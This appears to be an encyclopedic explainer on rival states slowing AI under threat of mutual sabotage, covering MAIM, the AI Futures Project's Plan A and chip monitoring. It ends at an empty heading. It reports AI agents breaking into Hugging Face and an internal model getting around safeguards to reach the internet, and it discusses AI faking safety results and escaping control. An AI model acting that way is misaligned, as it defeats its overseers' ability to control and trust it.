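# Slow, joint AI development by rival states under a mutual threat of sabotage

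## Why rival states might want to slow AI together

Some strategists propose that rival states, chiefly the United States and China, should hold back their most powerful AI, or advance it at an agreed pace, while each keeps the means to disable the other's programme. The model is the Cold War, when two governments that deeply distrusted each other limited some of their weapons while remaining able to destroy each other. In the AI version, the threat is sabotage, meaning any deliberate act by a state to disable or degrade another state's AI project, from covert cyber operations to missile strikes. Supporters disagree over how much the threat can achieve without a treaty and inspectors. Critics think it would fail, or would start the war it is meant to prevent.

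Sabotage has something to aim at because advanced AI needs a great deal of compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run their systems. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, liken compute to uranium in the nuclear age, when the states that secured the material could negotiate treaties and limit who else got the bomb. (Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt a former head of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI.)

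### What a government fears in a rival's project

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. A government watching a rival try to build it has to worry both that the rival might succeed and keep control of the AI, and that it might succeed and lose control.

If the rival keeps control of its superintelligence, it could gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on other states. Hendrycks and colleagues think this could happen because superintelligence would speed up all later military invention. They imagine AI that finds nuclear submarines at sea, or a missile defence good enough to stop retaliation. Even without such advances, a cyberweapon that could suddenly wreck a country's infrastructure would let its owner coerce rivals whose nuclear weapons still worked. Fear of a rival's future strength has led people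 to propose drastic measures before. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI would overturn the nuclear balance. He points out that nobody could test a disarming strike under real conditions, and that the defender can use decoys, randomise its movements and keep critical systems off any network. He may well be right, but Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. A government that expects to lose its deterrent next year has the same motive to attack whether or not its expectation is correct.

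States may also fear losing control of AI during an intelligence explosion, the rapid, self-reinforcing progress that could follow once AI systems do AI research without people. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace and is copied 10,000 times. Even if this sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year. They think a state that ran such a process at full speed would probably lose control of it, because current safeguards are only partly reliable and nobody can safely rehearse the later stages. This judgement is not based on experiments. If it is correct, losing control would be a catastrophe for everyone, including the state that built the system, so a government has reason to fear its own project as well as its rival's.

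### Why each side races anyway

The security dilemma is the standard explanation in international relations for why neither side goes slowly even if both would be safer doing so. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes how many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain once needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open. Any navy that big could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies, so other countries had to treat it as a threat whatever the British intended. A large AI project built for defence has the same problem because from abroad it looks much like a bid for dominance.

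Jervis works through the problem with two simple games. In the Stag Hunt, named after a story of Rousseau's, hunters eat well if all of them stay at their posts, but one who runs off after a rabbit ruins the hunt for everybody else. In the Prisoner's Dilemma each player does best by exploiting a partner who cooperates. Put in terms of AI, a state ranks the outcomes like this, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst):

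| Outcome for the state | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 1 | 2 |
| It races, the rival holds back | 2 | 1 |
| Both race | 3 | 3 |
| It holds back, the rival races | 4 | 4 |

Whether AI development is a Stag Hunt or a Prisoner's Dilemma depends largely on whether leaders expect to control what they build. A government that expects to lose control gains little by arriving first, so it is in a Stag Hunt. A government that expects to keep control and gain a decisive advantage is in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where the rational move in a single play is to race whatever the other side does. President Trump has repeatedly said that the nation that leads in AI "wins", as the Associated Press reported in *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), which fits the Prisoner's Dilemma. Beijing may not fear losing control either. According to Kyle Chan of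 the Brookings Institution, cited in The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?*, Chinese leaders do not see AI as an existential threat to humanity.

Cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma is easier if the players expect to keep meeting indefinitely, since each can answer cheating with cheating. Rivals often cooperate over trade or fishing this way. The prospect of retaliation helps less with AI, because a state that cheats once might gain a decisive advantage and leave its rival unable to respond.

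Rivals can end up racing even in the friendlier Stag Hunt. Jervis argues that the fear of being exploited, the bottom row of the table, drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a state values joint restraint at 10, racing alone at 8, a mutual race at 4, and holding back while the rival races at 0. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Restraint is then worth 10*p* and racing is worth 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*), so restraint is the better choice only if *p* is above two-thirds. If the bottom row is worth −30 instead of 0, because falling behind might mean subjugation, the state needs to be about 94% sure of its rival before it holds back, even though it still prefers joint restraint to every other outcome. A dependable way to stop a rival that runs ahead would make the bottom row less bad and so lower the required confidence,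 which is much of the appeal of sabotage.

American officials had a version of this argument over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had a large enough margin to survive a Soviet lead. Jervis quotes the advocates' reply: "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." He also cites a British army memo of 1903 about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author weighed what would happen if Britain built a line, if Russia built one, and if both did, but never mentioned the possibility that neither would.

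Leaders who reason this way may accept very large risks. Before the first atomic test, some Manhattan Project scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race would accept a 10 percent or greater risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was losing to an adversary.

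### Why the question became urgent in 2026

In 2026 AI was doing a growing share of AI research, and the people closest to the work began asking to slow it down. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that those companies believed they could be close to automating AI research and that no company or country felt able to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing, which means deliberately advancing AI more slowly than is technically possible. The same month, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower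 pace within nine hours of one another. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models that month, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, as Business Standard reported in *Is AI development outpacing human control?* On 30 November Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, put off the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. He described six weeks as "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, The Business Times reported in *‘Beyond our control’*. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model to research better ones. Hours after Amodei postponed the training, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how far superintelligence may surpass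 people.

Pauses of this kind restrain only the companies that take them. Amodei had written in September that global pacing "will require cooperation with China", in an essay that also urged Washington to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, as The New Indian Express noted in *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*. The two governments agreed that month to open what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. This is still far short of an agreement on the pace of AI development.

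### Deterrence, and cooperation between enemies

Deterrence means persuading a rival not to do something by changing what it expects to happen if it tries. A state can deter by punishment, which means threatening harm that would outweigh the rival's gain, or by denial, which means convincing the rival that the attempt will fail. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, applies both to protecting AI projects from attack. A state can harden and conceal its facilities so that an attack looks futile, or it can promise retaliation. Retaliation is a weaker threat when the attacker can stay hidden, as it often could after a cyber operation.

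A state that wants to stop a rival's AI project can also use denial or punishment. A threat to cripple the project before it succeeds is mostly denial, because the rival would not get the advantage it seeks. A threat to destroy the rival's other data centres as well if it breaks an agreement is punishment. Denial requires the saboteur to act in time and hit the right target. Punishment can come later, but it only deters if the rival believes it will come, and a rival close to a decisive advantage may decide that it can withstand the damage.

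Nuclear deterrence between the superpowers relied on the threat of punishment. Under mutual assured destruction, each side can devastate the other even after a surprise attack. This requires both to have a survivable second strike, meaning enough weapons that the enemy cannot find or destroy in its first strike, for instance on submarines or mobile launchers. Neither side then gains by striking first or has to fire quickly for fear of losing its arsenal. But if one side's weapons are exposed, its leaders have to decide during a crisis whether to launch them before they are destroyed.

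AI does not fit this pattern neatly. A data centre is a large fixed building, more like an exposed missile silo than a submarine. For the threat to hold, however, each side needs only to be able to hit the other's data centres after losing its own, and missiles kept away from the data centres could provide that ability. A state that relied on AI-run cyber operations to retaliate would be in a worse position, since the first strike might destroy the systems it needed.

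Vulnerability can help rivals cooperate. Jervis thought the best situation was one in which a state would not suffer greatly if the other side cheated, but would lose a great deal in the long run if cooperation collapsed. He thought mutual deterrence came close to this when neither side could protect itself. If a slowdown in AI could be arranged so that each government knew it could stop a rival from cheating, and knew it would lose its own computing industry in a general breakdown, it could meet the same conditions.

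Rival states do not need to be friendly to slow AI together. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin treated arms control as a form of military cooperation between potential enemies, meant to make war less likely, limit the damage if war came, and cut the cost of preparing for it. On this view, two states that expect the worst of each other can still find some weapons, or some ways of deploying them, that both are better off without. They might agree to disarm, or they might agree to keep weapons that make a surprise attack pointless.

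The parties need some protection against breakout, which is a secret or sudden advance by a party that had agreed to hold back. That usually means verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Agreements on AI are hard to verify. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, observe that civilian and military AI are deeply intertwined and often work identically, so inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets to tell them apart. Jervis's point that leaders cannot bind their successors adds a further difficulty. A partner that keeps the agreement today may have a different government, or a much better opportunity to cheat, in five years.

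### Three arrangements

Proposals for holding AI back under a threat of force differ mainly in what the rivals have to agree on beforehand.

Rival states could come to deter each other by threat of sabotage without negotiating a treaty. Each would watch the others' projects and imply that it would disable any bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The states could, however, have different ideas of what counts as a bid for dominance, and discover this only when one of them attacks.

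In a negotiated slowdown backed by mutual vulnerability, rival states agree on a pace of AI development, check each other's compliance, and keep their computing centres within reach of each other's weapons. When each side can destroy the other's centres but expects to lose its own if it does, the arrangement is called mutually assured compute destruction. Plan A, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would use a verified US-China slowdown to delay superintelligence to 2040. AI continues to advance under such a deal, so the states have to keep agreeing on the next permitted step.

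Under an inspected halt, no state may develop AI beyond a set limit, and inspectors check that all of them comply. Force is a last resort against a state that refuses inspection or that inspectors catch cheating. A halt avoids the continual bargaining over pace that slow joint development requires, but states must open their most sensitive facilities to an adversary and give up what they were racing for while the halt lasts.

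## The case that the threat of sabotage is enough

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is the only one of the three arrangements that rival states could enter without signing anything. Hendrycks and colleagues think it already exists in rough form, because the major powers can spy on each other's AI projects and damage them. On this view, governments mostly have to recognise that they are in it.

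### Why a rival would hold back

A state's superintelligence would endanger its rivals whether or not the state kept control of it, so Hendrycks and colleagues think those rivals would probably threaten or carry out sabotage. Promises would do little to reassure them. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) give the example of Russia, which would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

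The argument also requires that rivals can stop the project. Hendrycks and Khoja think they can, for now. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that a state cannot easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax enough for a well-resourced government to access their information. The supply chain for the best chips is fragile, and a powerful state could block it for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take a lot of time and effort that a company in a race would rather spend on developing AI.

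A government considering a bid for dominance should therefore expect to spend money on a project that a rival will cripple before it works. If it believes this, it holds back. The rival holds back for the same reason, and neither government has to trust the other.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reduces the argument to three premises: China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence, China therefore acts to prevent it, and the United States then backs down rather than risk a third world war. If all three hold, the United States will not develop superintelligence on its own. IAPS calls this the descriptive version of MAIM. The normative version recommends that the United States and China raise their AI capabilities slowly and safely together, under the continued threat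 of sabotage.

The prediction that sabotage would reliably stop a bid for dominance could be right, but sabotage would still be a terrible basis for policy if it brought a high risk of war. Hendrycks and colleagues defend both the prediction and the policy, although they say in an appendix that they are not calling for attacks on AI projects.

### Stopping a project instead of avenging it

Despite its name, MAIM relies more on denial than on retaliation, the basis of mutual assured destruction. A state disables a rival's project because the project looks dangerous, even if the rival has attacked nobody. Hendrycks and Khoja liken this to American efforts to set back Iran's nuclear programme. They add that MAIM does not depend on the victim knowing who was responsible, since the risk of sabotage can deter a government regardless of who carries it out.

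Retaliation deters a nuclear attack by making the gamble a bad one. In the formula that *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives for a nuclear standoff, π is the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, V is the gain if it does, D is the damage if it does not, and I covers the other costs of the attempt. The attacker breaks even when

πV = (1 − π)D + I.

If a first strike has a 10 percent chance of disarming the enemy, it is worthwhile only if the gain from success is more than nine times the damage from retaliation. According to the paper, there is no such restraint in a race for AI, because the winner would dominate the loser so completely that the loser could not retaliate. MAIM avoids this problem only if the sabotage comes before anyone has won.

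Suppose a state threatens only to stop its rival's bid for dominance. Success would be worth B to the rival, trying would set it back C whether or not it succeeds, and sabotage would stop the attempt with probability s. The bid is then worth making if (1 − s)B is greater than C. If B is 20 times C, sabotage has to succeed more than 95 percent of the time to make the bid not worth making. Threatening other things the rival values raises C and lowers the required success rate, but it also moves the regime closer to ordinary retaliation.

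Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues object that a state which gives up its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even against a state that does carry on. The threat could steer it away from the riskiest methods, and protecting the project would use up resources that would otherwise go into research. If it ignored milder interference and refused to negotiate, its rivals would also have much better evidence of its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja do not believe that a state expecting these consequences would press on no matter what. They may be right, but most of these benefits come from slowing a determined state or learning its intentions, so they don't show that the threat would stop it.

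### The ladder of responses

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses on an escalation ladder, a term from nuclear strategy for a series of steps of increasing severity:

| Step | What a state does | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Finds out what the rival is building | Little, since states already spy on each other |
| Covert sabotage | Quietly degrades the project | Discovery, or a victim who never notices |
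| Open cyberattack | Disrupts the project visibly | A public dispute and a reply in kind |
| Strikes on data centres | Destroys the project physically | War |
| Wider hostilities | Threatens or attacks targets unrelated to AI | A war that is no longer about AI |

Hendrycks and Khoja think physical strikes are probably unnecessary, because the lower steps of escalation should be enough. A threat to degrade a training run (the long computation that produces a new model) is also easier to believe than a threat to bomb a data centre, and a government can back down from it without public humiliation. They want states to use the lower steps partly as signals, each showing that the saboteur is more worried and prepared to go further.

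Covert sabotage is an awkward deterrent because the victim may mistake it for an ordinary technical failure. In that case, it may delay the project but won't deter anyone. To be deterred, the rival has to know that sabotage is a real possibility, even if no government ever admits to a particular operation.

States also need some idea of what would trigger escalation. The clearest trigger Hendrycks and Khoja offer is fully autonomous AI research, as distinct from research in which AI assists people. They think disruption would clearly be warranted if a rival state had a huge fleet of AI systems engineering the next generation of AI by themselves. They estimate that an intelligence explosion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. David Abecassis, a critic of MAIM, thinks it could take days to weeks. AI was already doing a growing share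 of AI research in 2026, so governments would also have to decide how little human involvement makes research fully autonomous.

Hendrycks and Khoja do not think the line has to be exact. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. They have not said how destructive, and no rival has tried to find out. Courts likewise enforce laws that depend on words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja would have states start with a vague line and clarify it through continuing talks, using early, mild sabotage as a message if the talks failed. The cyber example offers only limited support for this, because a country may have left the American power grid alone for lack of a pressing reason to attack it. A government that believes superintelligence is close has much more reason to test the line.

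### Why burying the data centres would not help

A state might try to escape the threat by protecting its project. No country can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles, so the obvious protection is to build deep underground. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, adding several years, and would push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would also be a hard engineering problem, and upgrading its chips might be impossible.

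Even then the data centre would be safe only from missiles. A rival could still try to reach it through the people who worked there or by hacking its software. The rival could also act during the years of construction, or threaten something else that the state valued. A government that built underground would fall behind in the race, reveal its intentions, and remain exposed to most of the escalation ladder.

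This reasoning depends on frontier AI needing enormous data centres. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI, published a research agenda called *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025). It notes that a small amount of extra training on an existing model might be enough to produce a dangerous capability. Rivals would find that much harder to detect and prevent than a large training run.

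Protecting AI projects from cyberattacks but not from missiles could be worse than not protecting them at all. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if the projects became highly resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, MAIM would depend solely on the threat of missiles. Without less escalatory options, a worried government would have to choose between doing nothing and starting a war.

### Keeping the threat from causing a war

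The superpowers faced a similar problem with missile defence. A country that could shoot down incoming missiles might feel safe enough to strike first, and its rival might build more missiles or attack early to avoid being disarmed. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Hendrycks and colleagues see a parallel with AI, where rivals would be more secure if neither tried to put its projects beyond the other's reach. The parallel supports MAIM less than it first appears to, because the superpowers preserved their vulnerability through a formal treaty rather than a tacit understanding.

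Most of the other measures Hendrycks and colleagues propose are meant to keep a clash over AI from escalating. Each government should make its escalation ladder known in advance, so that a rival does not mistake a limited cyberattack on an AI project for the start of a general war. States should get better at disabling projects with cyberattacks, so that they have less reason to use missiles. They should build large data centres far from cities, much as the superpowers kept missile silos away from them, so that a strike would kill fewer people. They should also keep advanced chips away from rogue states and extremists, whom threats may not deter.

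Governments would also need to tell a bid for dominance from ordinary commercial AI, or they might attack a data centre that was only running a chatbot. Spying gives them some of this information. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would also give states leverage to demand inspections, which they compare with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries could fly unarmed reconnaissance missions over each other's territory. They suggest that AI systems might one day do the inspecting, examining a facility's code on site and reporting only whether it complied. An AI inspector could protect trade and military secrets better than a human, who would remember what they saw, but both governments would have to trust it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than supporters of MAIM acknowledge.

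Barnett and Scher point out that security at AI companies has to be strong enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing dangerous models, yet weak enough for rival governments to see what the companies are doing and interfere. It is hard to imagine a company designing its security this way, or a government openly asking it to.

American policy had not taken up these measures by the summer of 2026. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the AI security field, describes the lack of a clear deterrence posture as a significant gap in US strategy. It recommends detailed classified guidance for officials and a shorter, deliberately less specific public statement. But the aim would be to deter other countries from stealing American models or attacking American AI infrastructure, by threatening responses such as sanctions. A state could, without contradiction, punish criminals and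 thieves while tolerating some sabotage of a bid for dominance. In practice, though, China would take a public promise to punish every attack on American AI as a sign that the United States did not accept the mutual vulnerability on which MAIM relies.

### Why not simply agree to stop?

Hendrycks and colleagues considered a moratorium and rejected it. Some proposals would have the major powers pause once tests showed that an AI had a dangerous ability, such as advanced hacking. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that armed forces want exactly those abilities. They also write that "without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged". They think a treaty nobody could verify would be "toothless", because each side would suspect the other of working in secret and carry on itself.

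States may have more self-interested reasons to support a moratorium than Hendrycks and colleagues allow. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, and calculates how harmful racing must be before pausing serves a state's own interests. One possible outcome is a "safe loss", in which the rival wins but the losing state remains safe. A government that thinks a safe loss is likely has less reason to race than one that expects to be subjugated if it loses. If both governments also think that racing would probably end in catastrophe, they may need little enforcement to stay out of the race. The disagreement is therefore partly about what leaders believe, which a mathematical model cannot settle.

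The complaint about verification also applies to MAIM. A state that cannot tell whether its rival is breaking a treaty will also struggle to tell when it is making a bid for dominance. Supporters of MAIM can answer that a saboteur needs only enough evidence to convince its own leaders, not proof that would satisfy an international body. This lower standard makes the threat easier to carry out, but it also raises the risk of an attack by mistake.

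Hendrycks and Khoja largely accept that the threat works better with an agreement. They say that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaties, while more stable forms include verification and enforcement. They want MAIM to hold off dangerous projects for some years, until states can move to an arrangement that both sides can verify. They see deterrence as the natural route to that arrangement, because wary governments will accept inspectors only if they have a strong reason to, and the danger of sabotage gives them one. States would then use their ability to disable a rival's project to enforce the agreement.

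In their closing pages, Hendrycks and colleagues turn from deterrence to the eventual development of superintelligence. They hope that countries made richer by AI will see more to gain from trade and good relations. If that happens, states could let AI research automate itself slowly under multilateral supervision, with little tolerance for risk and a negotiated division of the benefits. This is close to the slow, joint development that IAPS calls normative MAIM. It would require most of what a treaty requires, since the states would have to agree on how fast to go, who supervises and how to divide the benefits. Hendrycks and colleagues say little about how rivals would get from threatening each other's data centres to running such a programme together.

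### Slower, but not necessarily safe

Barnett and Scher examine a broader version of MAIM that they call the Threat of Sabotage. In this scenario AI stays at a low level because countries threaten to interfere with each other's progress, and sometimes do. They compare it with a world in which countries build the means to halt AI and then use them, one in which the US government races for control, and one in which governments largely leave AI companies alone:

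| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

"Bad lock-in" means that the world gets stuck with harmful conditions, such as a lasting global dictatorship. The ratings are the judgement of two researchers who prefer a halt, so they are weak evidence that a halt is better. The comparison between the Threat of Sabotage and an American race for dominance is more informative. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control as lower under the Threat of Sabotage, but the risk of war as equally high. In their view, sabotage gives safety research more time but doesn't make conflict between the great powers any less likely.

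Proponents think the regime's stability depends on how well states can see each other's projects, how easily they can sabotage them, and how long a breakout would take. Together, these determine whether a state can detect a breakout and stop it before it becomes decisive. If detection takes four months and sabotage another two, the regime fails against a rival that needs only five months to break out. A state can improve its chances by detecting the breakout sooner or acting faster, and two states that cooperate can also make breakouts slower.

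Barnett and Scher suggest that the states could do this by dismantling data centres and chip factories, as countries scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. But an AI already capable of automating AI research might let a state break out very quickly even with limited compute, so the states might have to delete their most advanced systems and go back to weaker ones. Proving that no copies remained would be difficult. Barnett and Scher also suggest banning data centres in bunkers or on submarines before anyone builds them. They observe that with enough of these changes, the regime would look much like an international system for halting AI.

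The options for sabotage might also run out. A victim learns from each attack and fixes the weakness that allowed it, so a threat that works one year may not work five years later. Barnett and Scher leave open whether repeated sabotage is viable, and they are quite uncertain whether the regime would come about at all.

Barnett and Scher's deeper worry is that people could lose control of AI even if deterrence succeeds. In their scenario, the United States and China credibly promise not to seek a decisive advantage over each other. Both might still rush towards superintelligence for the economic benefits. Barnett and Scher think this would probably be safer than an international arms race, but it could still produce a misaligned superintelligence, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend. The threat of sabotage would prevent this only if governments treated a commercial rush as dangerous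 in itself, even when their own companies took part.

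## The case for a negotiated slowdown backed by the power to destroy computing centres

The threat of sabotage might stop one state from seizing a decisive advantage, but it does little to slow a commercial rush that both powers join. Under Plan A, the United States and China would hold back their own companies as well as each other's. They would agree to limit how capable AI may become, monitor nearly all the chips that could train it, and each build new data centres where the other could destroy them if the agreement collapsed.

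The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a story that runs year by year from the present to 2040, with more than a dozen supplements on topics such as verification and economics. Thomas Larsen led the work, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, runs the group. They offer the story as a recommendation, not a prediction. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the United States makes only good decisions because the authors stipulate it, while other countries behave naturally and try to thwart America when that serves their interests. A story like this can test whether the parts of a plan fit together, but it can't show that a real American government would choose the plan.

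### From a deal in 2029 to superintelligence in 2040

In the scenario, AI companies would build superintelligence in 2030 if nobody intervened. That is Larsen's median estimate, and Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that he expects it sooner. Congress passes a transparency law in 2027, but it does little to change the race. AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and in 2029 the new administration proposes joint regulation to China.

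China accepts because its leaders share the American fear that AI is moving too fast. They are also losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit them better than continuing it. This assumes that they become more worried about AI than they appeared to be in 2026.

Commentators have dated the plan's pause differently. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, has software progress pausing from about 2030, while Alexander puts the pause in the mid-2030s. Both are right, because the two governments hold back different things at different times:

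| When | What they hold back | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| After the 2029 deal | All new training runs, temporarily | Use of existing AI, while negotiators settle the rules |
| From about 2030 | Progress through better software | Growth in compute |
| Early to mid-2030s | AI above a ceiling that both countries raise together | Training of more capable AI below the ceiling |
| From the mid-2030s | AI more capable than the best human experts | Wide use of expert-level AI, including for safety research |
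| 2040 | Nothing, if the safety problems are solved | Development of superintelligence |

AI can improve when developers use more compute or find better algorithms, and Plan A relies mainly on compute. Companies may still look for better algorithms, but they have to publish them, and an international consortium decides which ones are too dangerous to use. Davidson criticises the reliance on compute but grants that it probably makes AI safer. A very large model can be highly capable while reasoning in text that people can read, whereas an equally capable smaller model might have to reason in an internal code that nobody can follow.

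The world's stock of AI compute therefore keeps growing, about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033 and more slowly after that. By 2040 it is roughly 10,000 times as large as in 2030. A race that broke out then would be far faster than one in 2030, so the plan depends heavily on being able to destroy the new compute.

Life would still change quickly under the slowdown. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, the scenario has the economy growing by about 85 percent a year by 2032–33, and only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. The government supports everyone else with a dividend funded by the new wealth. Countries also agree to limit growth to one doubling a year, because uneven growth could upset the balance of power just as a secret AI project could. In Alexander's example, if the American economy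 grew by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent, then after ten years the American economy would be nine times as large relative to China's as it was at the start.

The pause in the mid-2030s is meant to give developers time for alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend. They cannot yet be sure that their expert-level AI is trustworthy, so they confine it to guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and they have AI from other companies and countries monitor it. They first try to make this AI honest enough to do safety research without faking the results. Then they put vast numbers of copies to work on AI designs that people can understand better or even prove safe.

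Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve alignment in a decade by themselves. He finds it plausible that they could do it in a few years with a billion honest AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed. If they fail, the plan lets the pause continue indefinitely, so 2040 is not a deadline. In the scenario, they succeed, and governments give AI the final say over a few catastrophic decisions, such as whether to launch nuclear weapons, while people go on making ordinary policy. An intelligence explosion soon follows. Alexander says it comes that soon mainly for narrative reasons, and that if the trusted AI needed until 2100 to be sure, people should wait.

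The riskiest assumption may be that developers can tell when the AI has stopped faking. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, expects people working with AI on alignment to converge on wrong answers. He thinks the honest answer would probably be to back off from superintelligence altogether, and that people would be unlikely to listen. Soares still calls the scenario the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen. He doubts the plan would work as written, but thinks trying it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to stop.

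### Keeping watch on nearly all the chips

The two governments would not have to trust each other if each could see where the other's chips were and how they were being used. They would start by tracking new chips. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, can design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories can make them. Both governments would order these firms to supply only licensed customers and would send inspectors to make sure they did.

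Then they would look for existing chips. Most are in giant data centres that use as much electricity as whole power plants produce, and sales records would help trace the rest. Alexander reports that the authors expect to find 98.5 percent of them this way. Owners would have to move these chips into licensed data centres, which the other country's auditors could inspect. The auditors would also check the monitoring equipment for tampering. During the first freeze, the equipment only has to confirm that the chips are running existing AI, not training new AI. Once training resumes, it has to show that developers train only in the audited centres and stay under the agreed ceiling.

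Alexander thinks the monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready. According to 80,000 Hours, the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. If this is right, money is no obstacle, but the schedule may be. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman points out that the project's own assessment lists many essential systems that do not exist yet, and that core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has not begun or is not on track.

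The missing 1.5 percent of chips limits how long the deal can safely last. The authors assume that China hides them all and uses them to train the most dangerous military AI it can, and calculate that it would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. They want the deal to achieve its purpose before then. Letting the declared data centres grow also helps, because a secret project using smuggled chips would fall steadily further behind the declared ones.

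Counting chips shows how much AI research a country could do, but not whether the research is dangerous. Plan A therefore requires companies to publish what happens in their training centres, including the design of their models, how they train them and how they try to make them safe. Centres that serve customers could stay private. Outside scientists could then spot unsafe methods, and the public could see what values a company was giving its AI. Kokotajlo cares about this partly because he fears both a foreign enemy and a company or president with a secret army of obedient AI.

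The models themselves would stay closed. Anyone can strip the safeguards from a downloadable model, and terrorists could then use it to design a biological weapon. A secret project could also use a downloadable expert-level model to start an intelligence explosion. On the scenario's default assumptions, it takes only two months to get from AI that outperforms the top human experts to superintelligence.

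Even so, publishing the methods might help someone cheat. When the AI Futures Project announced the plan online, one reader argued that open research would eventually reveal a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware, and that governments should restrict what AI researchers may tell each other. The project replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI, though it was open to going further if the political will existed. Another participant noted that if only the two governments shared dangerous methods, each could run superintelligence in secret and would know that the other could too. Openness does not remove that danger if someone discovers a sufficiently efficient method, but it lets both governments learn of the method when everyone else does and decide together how to respond.

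Open research and a slower pace would let other developers catch up, which the authors want because they think it would be terrible for a few companies or one government to own all the best AI. They expect several companies in several countries to reach the same level by the mid-2030s pause. The United States' share of compute would fall from 80 percent before the deal to 35 percent by 2040, while China's would rise from 8 to 20 percent and everyone else's from 12 to 45 percent. These terms would appeal to Beijing, but Washington might object to losing so much of its share.

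### How mutually assured compute destruction works

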